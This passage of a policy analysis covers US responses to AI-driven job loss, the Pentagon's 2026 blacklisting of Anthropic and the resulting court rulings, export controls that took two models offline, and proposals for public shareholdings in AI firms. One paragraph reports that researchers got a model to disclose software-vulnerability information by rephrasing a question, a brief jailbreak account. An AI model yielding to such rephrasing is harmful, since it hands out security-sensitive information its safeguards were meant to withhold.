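| Federal layoff reporting | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) | Large employers would tell the Labor Department how many jobs they cut or left unfilled because of AI | Introduced in November 2025. It lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
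| State layoff reporting | New York's labour department | Employers giving notice of mass layoffs say whether automation contributed | In use since March 2025 |
| Robot tax | Senator Bernie Sanders | Large companies would pay a tax when they replace workers with machines | Proposed in an October 2025 staff report |
| Token tax | Dario Amodei | About 3% of the revenue from AI models, for the government to redistribute | A suggestion made in May 2025 |
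| Smaller tax breaks for computing | Advisers to Oregon's governor | Halve the length of property-tax waivers, and charge data centres a school fee worth 30% of the tax they avoid | Recommended to legislators for the 2027 session |
| Wage insurance and retraining | Congress, for workers displaced by trade | Retraining, and for some workers over 50 half the pay lost by taking a worse job, up to $10,000 over two years | Congress let the scheme lapse in 2022 |
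| Universal basic income | Amodei, among others | Regular payments to every household or adult | A suggestion, which Amodei repeated in June 2026 |

The lapsed scheme covered people who lost work to imports but not those who lost it to machines, a distinction that many voters also make. The Hawley–Warner bill would count vacancies that employers left unfilled because of AI, which tallies of announced layoffs miss.

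How much the token tax could pay each person depends on how many people share it. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in about $40 billion a year, so a 3% tax would raise $1.2 billion. Divided among the 142,393 people whose layoffs American employers attributed to AI from January to November, that would be about $8,400 each. If AI displaced 1.5 million people a year, the average rate in Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast, each would get $800. Divided among all 270 million or so American adults, it would be less than $5 each. Other companies would pay too, and revenue is growing, but a tax of this size could at most help the people AI has displaced so far. Paying every household would require a far larger tax or a claim on the companies' profits, which is the appeal of Sanders's plan for public shareholding.

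### Whether such measures prevent a takeover or prepare one

Modest measures may relieve the pressure by dividing the coalition that wants action. In July, New Mexico legislators dismissed a moratorium backed by Micaela Lara Cadena and other colleagues. She now worries about its new supporters. Some of them helped bring a huge data-centre campus to the state, and she thinks they are "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". If she is right, a pause can satisfy most voters and leave those who want much more without allies. Wage insurance could work in the same way, since a designer who has found a new job and receives half the lost pay has less reason to want the government to seize OpenAI.

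Opposition to data centres is also an odd basis for public ownership, because the residents who voted for bans want the companies to build less. A government that owned half of OpenAI would profit when the company built more, so it would have a reason to override those residents, much as Trump hopes to do by offering public land.

People who expect modest measures to lead to stronger ones can point to Texas, where a halt did not save Abbott, whose challenger promised a firmer one. They can also argue that payments don't address the grievance, since surveys by Borwein and Jacobs suggest that some people would rather keep their work than receive help after losing it. Layoff reporting could increase or reduce hostility. An official count of jobs lost to AI would give politicians a figure to use against the companies, but a low count would calm people who now believe that AI is behind most layoffs.

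So far the relief argument seems stronger. Demands on data centres have escalated from conditions to pauses and sometimes bans, but none of the local measures asked for a share of profits. That could change if unemployment rose quickly, because the small schemes would run out of money just as many more people needed them. Congress would then struggle to agree on bigger ones, and the Senate's 60-vote rule would also hinder a bill to nationalise a frontier developer. A president faces fewer obstacles. The Trump administration negotiated its 2025 stake in Intel without a new vote in Congress, so if Congress deadlocked over wage insurance or a token tax, bargaining for shares could be the quickest response.

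## Government control without ownership

A president can direct a company without owning any of it, and in 2026 the Trump administration tried several ways to do this with AI developers. It banned Anthropic from military work after the company refused its contract terms, imposed an export control that led Anthropic to take two models offline, and got OpenAI to delay the release of a model. Officials found it easier to stop a company from selling a product than to make it supply one on the government's terms. The administration cited military need and security, so these episodes are better evidence of what a government can do than of what it would do if voters were angry about jobs.

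### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

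In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions.

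Anthropic could not have enforced its limits by technical means, because Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, runs on systems that Anthropic cannot see into or switch off. The Pentagon was therefore mostly asking to be released from a promise to respect those limits.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop its own partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

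### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War. Its main power is the priority order, which works in four steps:

1. The president, or a department acting for the president, decides that an order is necessary for national defence.
2. The department places the order with a company that is able to fill it.
3. The company must accept the order and fill it before those of other customers. The Act protects it if those customers sue over the delay.
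4. The government pays for what it receives, at prices no higher than the company charges for comparable orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, for example by telling a cloud company to reserve chips for a government project. The Act's gentler powers include loans and promises to buy, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Officials can also demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to order developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

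The Defense Production Act does not let the government take a company's shares, profits or board seats. The 1950 version allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so engineers who object to the work can resign. Resignations matter more at an AI developer than at a steel mill, because a few hundred people may have most of the relevant skills.

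Nobody has tested whether the Act reaches frontier models, and the answer probably depends on what the government orders:

- **Use of an existing model.** This is the easiest case for the government, because it resembles buying any other service ahead of other customers. But the Act's regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could say that its two limits are such terms. The government could reply that the rule is about price and payment.
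- **The model's weights.** Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic already provides finished models for Pentagon systems, so an order for another one might look like ordinary business. A developer that has never handed over its weights could argue that it does not supply them.
- **New training.** Claude models do not take updates as ordinary software does. To remove a behaviour that Anthropic trained into one, the company would have to train a replacement. It could object that the government was ordering a product that did not exist, and perhaps that compelled training is compelled speech.

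In 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors give priority to building ventilators, which it did not normally make. This is only a partial precedent for ordering new products, because GM was already preparing to build the ventilators. An order to retrain a model against its developers' will would be harder to defend in court and harder to check, since officials might not notice poor work.

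According to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, Trump says the Act and existing national security laws are enough to deal with AI threats, but experts warn that they have not been tried on frontier models. The priority power also expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it, probably along with the government funding and other authorities that Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists as running out on 11 December. Congress has renewed the Act many times, and in October Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production.

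### The ban and the two court rulings

Hegseth carried out his threat to blacklist the company but did not invoke the Act. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused the clause. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and provide much of Anthropic's computing.

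In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label is meant for suppliers whose products might let an enemy sabotage military systems, and no American company had publicly received it before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. The company estimated that it could lose between half and all of its military-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

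Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin, the judge in the California case, suspended the bans and one of the designations. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and Lin (2026) said explicitly that the Pentagon could switch to other suppliers. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation because it was reluctant to interfere with wartime military purchasing to protect one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

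The courts reached opposite final results, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the definitions.

| | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
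| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious tampering or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious tampering, taking data or other manipulation |
| Hostile motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the judges | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused the contract clause |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | Two judges upheld the designation and one dissented |

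Lin had strong evidence for her view of the motive. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that its technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat, then emailed Amodei two days later that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By the time of the ruling, the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a later model. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and that several agencies had acted unlawfully in following Trump's directive.

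The appeals court majority considered it manipulation for Anthropic to train Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges relied on past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. On free speech, the judges noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views on military AI.

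Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. This reading seems very broad, since almost every software supplier can change or withdraw its product. If the ruling stands, the government will have a powerful way to punish suppliers over contract terms, including suppliers outside the AI industry.

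Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one covering nearly every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration asked the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

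### What the Pentagon gained

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic but did not change its terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June, and that in September it expected to finish moving its classified work by October. On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the military had relied on Anthropic's models during the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The company had some protection because the military could not stop using its models immediately.

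OpenAI, one of the replacements, says its Pentagon contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the restrictions that Hegseth would not accept from Anthropic. The exact wording may differ in important ways, and Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Still, the similarity gives some support to Lin's view that Anthropic's public defiance was part of the offence.

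Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects government networks, began using the company's security model Mythos around April, according to news reports that Lin cited. In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. The federal government therefore had no single policy toward Anthropic, because officials who wanted to punish the company were competing with others who wanted its products.

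### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The department achieved more in one day than the Pentagon had in months. Export controls can affect sales inside the United States because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw the product from everyone.

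The order reportedly began with Amazon, even though Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this to the White House. Amazon's alarm may have been sincere, but it also sells rival models. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code.

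The restriction was temporary, but it showed that officials could switch off a leading commercial product without a new law, a hearing or a published explanation. Chris Wysopal, one of the signatories, complained that nothing about the process was open. The Cairo Review says that cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision, and that nobody has settled who has the authority to make it. It also warns that such interventions may drive foreign customers towards open models from China, which Washington cannot withdraw.

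### Requests and voluntary agreements

The government has also shaped model releases without giving orders. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary 30-day process in which developers let the government examine a model before release, with the NSA running the tests. The order rejected any licensing of frontier models. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation about big launches. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the White House Accord of September 2026 added more voluntary commitments.

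A company can legally refuse a request, but it knows what happened to Fable 5. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, predicted just after that episode that OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. Informal control may also last longer than orders, because it leaves courts less to review. Anthropic could challenge a formal designation, but a company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge, and the public may never learn what officials asked for or why.

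Some of this cooperation is surely voluntary. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, and a developer that shares its model early gets help finding dangerous flaws. Companies also prefer one known process to surprises like the one in June, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from government pressure.

### Whether this amounts to soft nationalisation

The Cairo Review agrees with Kalash that soft nationalisation is under way, and describes the main contest as one over authority, not ownership. In these episodes, however, officials took no share of the companies' profits and no seats on their boards. Anthropic kept the two limits that started the dispute, and investors valued it at over $900 billion within months of the ban, although Lin's injunction had shielded it from much of the damage. The government's interventions were also sporadic. Apart from the voluntary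 testing process, they were reactions to a quarrel or a reported flaw, and different agencies took conflicting approaches.

Government control over releases comes closest to soft nationalisation. If developers routinely show officials each new model and wait when asked, the government has a say in the most important decision an AI company makes, while investors bear all the costs of delay. Most defence manufacturers already work under a similar arrangement. It would become much firmer if Congress made the testing compulsory, or if courts confirmed that the Defense Production Act applies to models.

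### What the episodes suggest about job losses

Public anger over job loss had no visible influence on any of these decisions. The Pentagon wanted wider use of Claude, the opposite of what people worried about automation want. A government that depends on frontier models for war and cyber defence also has a reason to keep their developers rich and fast-moving.

The legal tools are poorly suited to dealing with job losses. A supply-chain designation keeps a product out of government work, an export control keeps it from foreigners, and a priority order makes a company produce more for the state. None of them directly stops an insurance company from replacing its claims staff with Claude, or pays the staff who lose their jobs. A president who wanted to do either would probably need to go through Congress or bargain with the companies.

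However, presidents do stretch security laws to cover domestic complaints. Trump directed the $150 million to fuel production in response to high prices as well as war, and experts told CBS News that it was unlikely to lower prices much. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy by expanding the meaning of national defence. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such intervention, but the fuel order is a good example of the pattern.

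Security can also serve as a pretext. Lin concluded that the Pentagon cited fears of sabotage to hide its wish to make an example of a critic, but the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's account and deferred to its judgment. If judges usually defer in this way, a president under pressure over unemployment could act against an AI developer on security grounds without mentioning jobs. The president would still need a plausible security complaint, and frontier models that can find thousands of software flaws will continue to provide grounds for one.

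## Public shareholdings in AI companies

Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Sam Altman have all suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. Sanders would take half of each company by law and use the voting rights. Altman has reportedly proposed that each company give up 5%, and Trump has not named a figure. None of these ideas had become policy by early December 2026, but the government owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and has taken stakes in about 40 other companies. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund that it controls.

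| Proposal or holding | Size | What the company gets in return | Votes | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class of share, and half of all later issues | Nothing | Full votes and board seats | Payments to everyone, plus health care, education and housing | Before the Senate until January 2027 |
| OpenAI's reported idea | 5% of each leading American developer | No cash | Not reported | Perhaps yearly payments, as in Alaska | Early talks reported in July, no deal announced |
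| OpenAI's April 2026 paper | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Payments to citizens from a diversified fund | Discussion paper |
| Trump's statements | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly dividends for households | No plan announced |
| Intel stake | 9.9% | $8.9 billion, mostly grants it was already due | Government votes with the board on most matters | None fixed | In place since August 2025 |
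| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5%, perhaps more later | Nothing | None | Donations and perhaps direct payments | Set up, but rules not yet published |

### What a stake costs the other owners

If a company with 100 shares gave the state five new ones, the state would own 5 out of 105, slightly less than 5%. To give the state a fraction *s* of its shares, a company must issue *s*/(1−*s*) new shares for each existing one. A 5% stake therefore requires 5.26 new shares per hundred. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a 50% stake requires one new share for every old one, so 100 shares become 200. Every other owner's percentage shrinks by the fraction *s*.

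At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). A 50% stake would have been worth $426 billion. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion and a 50% stake $625 billion. If Anthropic gave away a 5% stake in new shares and the value of the whole company stayed the same, its share price would fall from December's record of $122.18 to about $116. Giving away a 50% stake would lower the price to about $61.

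The other owners lose these amounts only because the state would pay nothing. Suppose the 100 shares are worth $1 each. If the company gives the state 5.26 new shares, each share falls to 95 cents. If it sells them to the state at $1 each, it gains $5.26 in cash and each share is still worth $1.

### Sanders's bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders published his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The company would have to pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of each class of its stock, regardless of any limits in its charter on issuing shares. Companies that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the tax rate were 60%.

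The bill's definition of an AI business includes not only chatbots but also large data centres, the chips and computers in them, advanced robotics, and any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that Tesla, Nvidia and Dell would have to pay. Reason also assumes that all of a company's income would count towards the $200 million, but the bill counts only the AI business's receipts.

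Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, so Google would have to separate Gemini from search. The bill also forbids anyone engaged in another business from "holding" an AI company, but it doesn't define the word. Read literally, this would force Amazon to give up its 14.6% stake in Anthropic, though the drafters may have meant to cover only controlling owners.

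*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the tax as one-time, which is true only of existing shares. Whenever a company later issued a share, including to an employee, it would have to issue another to the fund. This would make raising money much more expensive. If OpenAI raised $10 billion from private investors, the fund would still own half the company, including half of the new money. The new investors would insist on shares worth what they had paid, so the earlier private owners would lose $5 billion. On the same terms, OpenAI's $122 billion round in March would have cost them about $61 billion. OpenAI depends on such rounds to cover its losses, so it would probably have to borrow more or build less. Sanders might not mind if it built less, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

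A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, part of the Treasury, would run the fund. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the shares and put its representatives on company boards. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

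With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority. It could not pass a measure if every other owner voted against it, but there are always some who don't vote, so the commission would usually win. At Anthropic, the rule that the commission gets half of every class of shares would matter more than the number of ordinary shares it received. Anthropic's founders control the general vote through a single share, and its trust elects four of the seven directors through another. The company would have to issue a second copy of each. The commission would then have as much say as the trust over those four seats, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie between them.

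Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion at the time, so half of each company would have supplied only about 13% of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and the AI divisions of larger firms. Reason argues that the tax would itself lower these valuations.

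The $1,000 payments are also uncertain. Congress would have to appropriate the money and could spend some of it on services instead. The fund would need cash, but fast-growing companies often reinvest their earnings rather than paying dividends. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell its shares. If it sold shares anyway, it would need buyers for $350 billion of them every year, about three times what Anthropic raised in November.

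Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January without the votes to force it through, and Sanders will have to introduce the bill again. Courts would also have to decide whether the government may collect a tax in shares.

### What OpenAI and Trump have suggested

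Altman raised the idea before Sanders did. He first suggested government stakes in the big AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which included a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI did not propose a size for the fund or a way to pay for it, and described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

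Gardels also recalls an earlier, more specific proposal by Altman, under which companies above a certain valuation would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 5% of each company after two years, 22% after ten and half after 27. Its stake would therefore match the reported 5% proposal within two years and eventually reach Sanders's figure.

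The Financial Times reported the proposal for OpenAI to give the US government a 5% stake at the start of July. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a person familiar with the matter described the talks as very preliminary. The shares might instead go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Anthropic has proposed similar capital accounts for everybody, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

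A 5% stake might be welcome, but it would pay each person too little to replace a salary. Alaska's Permanent Fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan. It paid each of them $1,000 in 2025. Five per cent of OpenAI is worth about $180 for each American. If Anthropic, Alphabet and SpaceX also contributed 5% of their entire businesses, including search and rockets, a fund that paid out 5% a year would give each person about $60 a year at recent valuations.

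Trump has welcomed the idea but has not settled any of its terms. In June 2026 he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics, according to a Reuters column by Mike Dolan. Later that month he said that a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the gains arrive, instead of taxing the winners afterwards.

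Axios expects a deal with the AI companies to need an act of Congress. The administration bought its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. There is no comparable programme for AI models, so a negotiated stake in OpenAI would be harder to arrange quickly than the Intel deal was. Congress would in any case have to approve spending the proceeds on households if they went through the Treasury.

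### The shares Washington already owns

Trump's second administration has acquired company shares faster than any before it. The Cato Institute's *The US Government's Equity Portfolio Hits 40 Companies* counted 40 deals that officials had announced or completed, and the total later rose to 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Wall Street Journal article, republished as Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, counted 43, including warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), and put the total cost at around $30 billion. Of those 43 deals, 16 are in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 in chips and nine in quantum computing.

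The terms vary a great deal:

| Company | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, chips | $8.9 billion | 9.9% of the shares |
| US Steel | Consent to its purchase by Nippon Steel of Japan | A "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions |
| MP Materials, rare-earth magnets | $400 million | Preferred stock that can convert into ordinary shares, and a ten-year warrant |
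| Lithium Americas, mining | More time to repay a federal loan | Warrants to buy 5% |
| Trilogy Metals, mineral exploration | $35.6 million | 10% of the shares |

US Steel gave the government some control, while Intel gave it a share of profits. The Intel stake is the largest federal shareholding, but so far it gives officials very little formal say. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board on most matters. The government can buy another 5%, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

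The government's $8.9 billion investment in Intel, for a 10% stake, consisted of $5.7 billion in awarded but unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Intel's owners therefore gave up a tenth of the company largely for money it already had reason to expect. A few days before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. He then suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed. The investment has since multiplied in value, and Trump told Fortune magazine in May 2026 that he "should have asked for more".

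Nvidia may be the next company in which the government takes a stake. Trump said in November that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He told CNBC that he would have loved a stake but did not want to get sued. Semafor reported in December that he was still considering one.

Most of these companies wanted money from the government, but Anthropic does not need it. The frontier developers want Washington's permission to release their models and sell them abroad. If one of them gave the government shares, the obvious thing to get in exchange would be gentler regulation.

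The deals could outlast Trump. Democrats in Congress plan to investigate them, partly because the administration made them without congressional approval, but several former Biden officials like the general idea. Jake Sullivan and Peter Harrell have each proposed a formal federal investment fund, and Doug Farrar, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, said that stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage over the industry. The Cato Institute, which opposes such holdings, worries that the investigations will end with Congress making the portfolio permanent.

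### Funds that the companies control

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at early December prices, to a Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund may donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly and support efforts to deal with AI's effect on work. It may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes through the fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their own equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

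The board may also add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold from the baseline and each step meant a 50% rise on the previous one, there would be five steps and the fund would end up with about 15%. If each step were instead half of the original baseline, there would be 18 steps and the fund could approach 40%. Anthropic has not explained which it means or whether there is a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The additions are at the board's discretion, so the fund might never grow.

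Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so nobody outside the company can require a payment. Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public, which would at least have put them out of the company's control.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is much larger, worth roughly $260 billion at November's valuation. The Foundation also controls OpenAI, which gives it more formal power than the government would get from any stake smaller than the one Sanders proposes. But its directors do not answer to voters, and Americans have no more right to its money than to any other charity's. Both arrangements could leave the public with a lot of money from AI and no say over AI. Altman's 5% would do roughly the same if the shares came without votes.

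### Arguments for and against

The best argument for a public stake is that it works like insurance. If AI replaces a lot of work, tax revenue from wages will fall while AI companies' profits rise, so a fund that owns part of those companies would grow when displaced workers most needed help. If AI disappoints, the fund will be worth less, but fewer people will need it. Gardels makes a version of this case, pointing out that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, so most people would get little of the gain unless ownership changes. A government can also collect shares from companies that have no profits to tax, such as OpenAI.

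Sanders argues instead that the public is owed a share because the companies trained their models on everyone's books, songs, code and conversations. That seems a weaker basis for taking exactly half, since search engines also depend on what other people wrote, and the argument might equally support paying the people who made that material. The argument helps explain why public ownership of AI appeals to people who would not want the government to own a car company, though support in polls depends heavily on how the question is worded.

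Critics' most common objection, which Kalash raises, is that a government may go easy on a company it partly owns. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares such a government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Axios makes the same point about model releases. If delaying a release would reduce OpenAI's value by 2%, or $25 billion, a 5% public stake would lose $1.25 billion and a 50% stake $12.5 billion, and an official considering the delay might reasonably wonder how that would look. Defenders can reply that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax without going soft on every profitable company, but that tax applies to all companies, so it gives officials no reason to prefer OpenAI to a competitor.

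A fund that paid everyone $1,000 would give the public a financial interest in companies automating more jobs. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by telling the fund's directors to put safety and workers ahead of profit, at some cost to the dividend. Reason argues that this defeats the purpose, because companies that act against their financial interests will not produce the promised payments.

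Owning shares in all the competitors would also raise an antitrust problem. American Action Forum notes that antitrust law generally forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing companies, whereas the commission would have representatives on the boards of all of them. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' behaviour, but the ban would be hard to enforce because all the commission's directors would have the same instructions. Owning shares in only one developer would be worse for competition. Altman's plan avoids that by including every leading company, although the government might still favour its partners over smaller developers outside the arrangement.

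Altman's proposal is more open to the charge that companies are buying protection. It became public days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues from the opposite political direction that voluntary stakes would co-opt the movement for a compulsory tax. Companies could not use a tax to win favours, because every company above the threshold would have to pay it. But the public would own a much larger share under a tax, which would increase worries about political control.

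Some critics would rather the government tax AI companies than own shares in them. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer by writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax on revenue or profits would be simpler and would give officials no shareholder votes to misuse. But a tax on today's profits would raise little, because most of the developers' present value consists of profits that investors expect years from now.

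The Center Square reports another objection to Sanders's bill, that it would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still treat a company that moves as American if its old shareholders own more than half of it, or if it is run mainly from the United States and does substantial business there. A developer would have to move its executives and find mostly new owners to escape the bill, but new companies could still start elsewhere.

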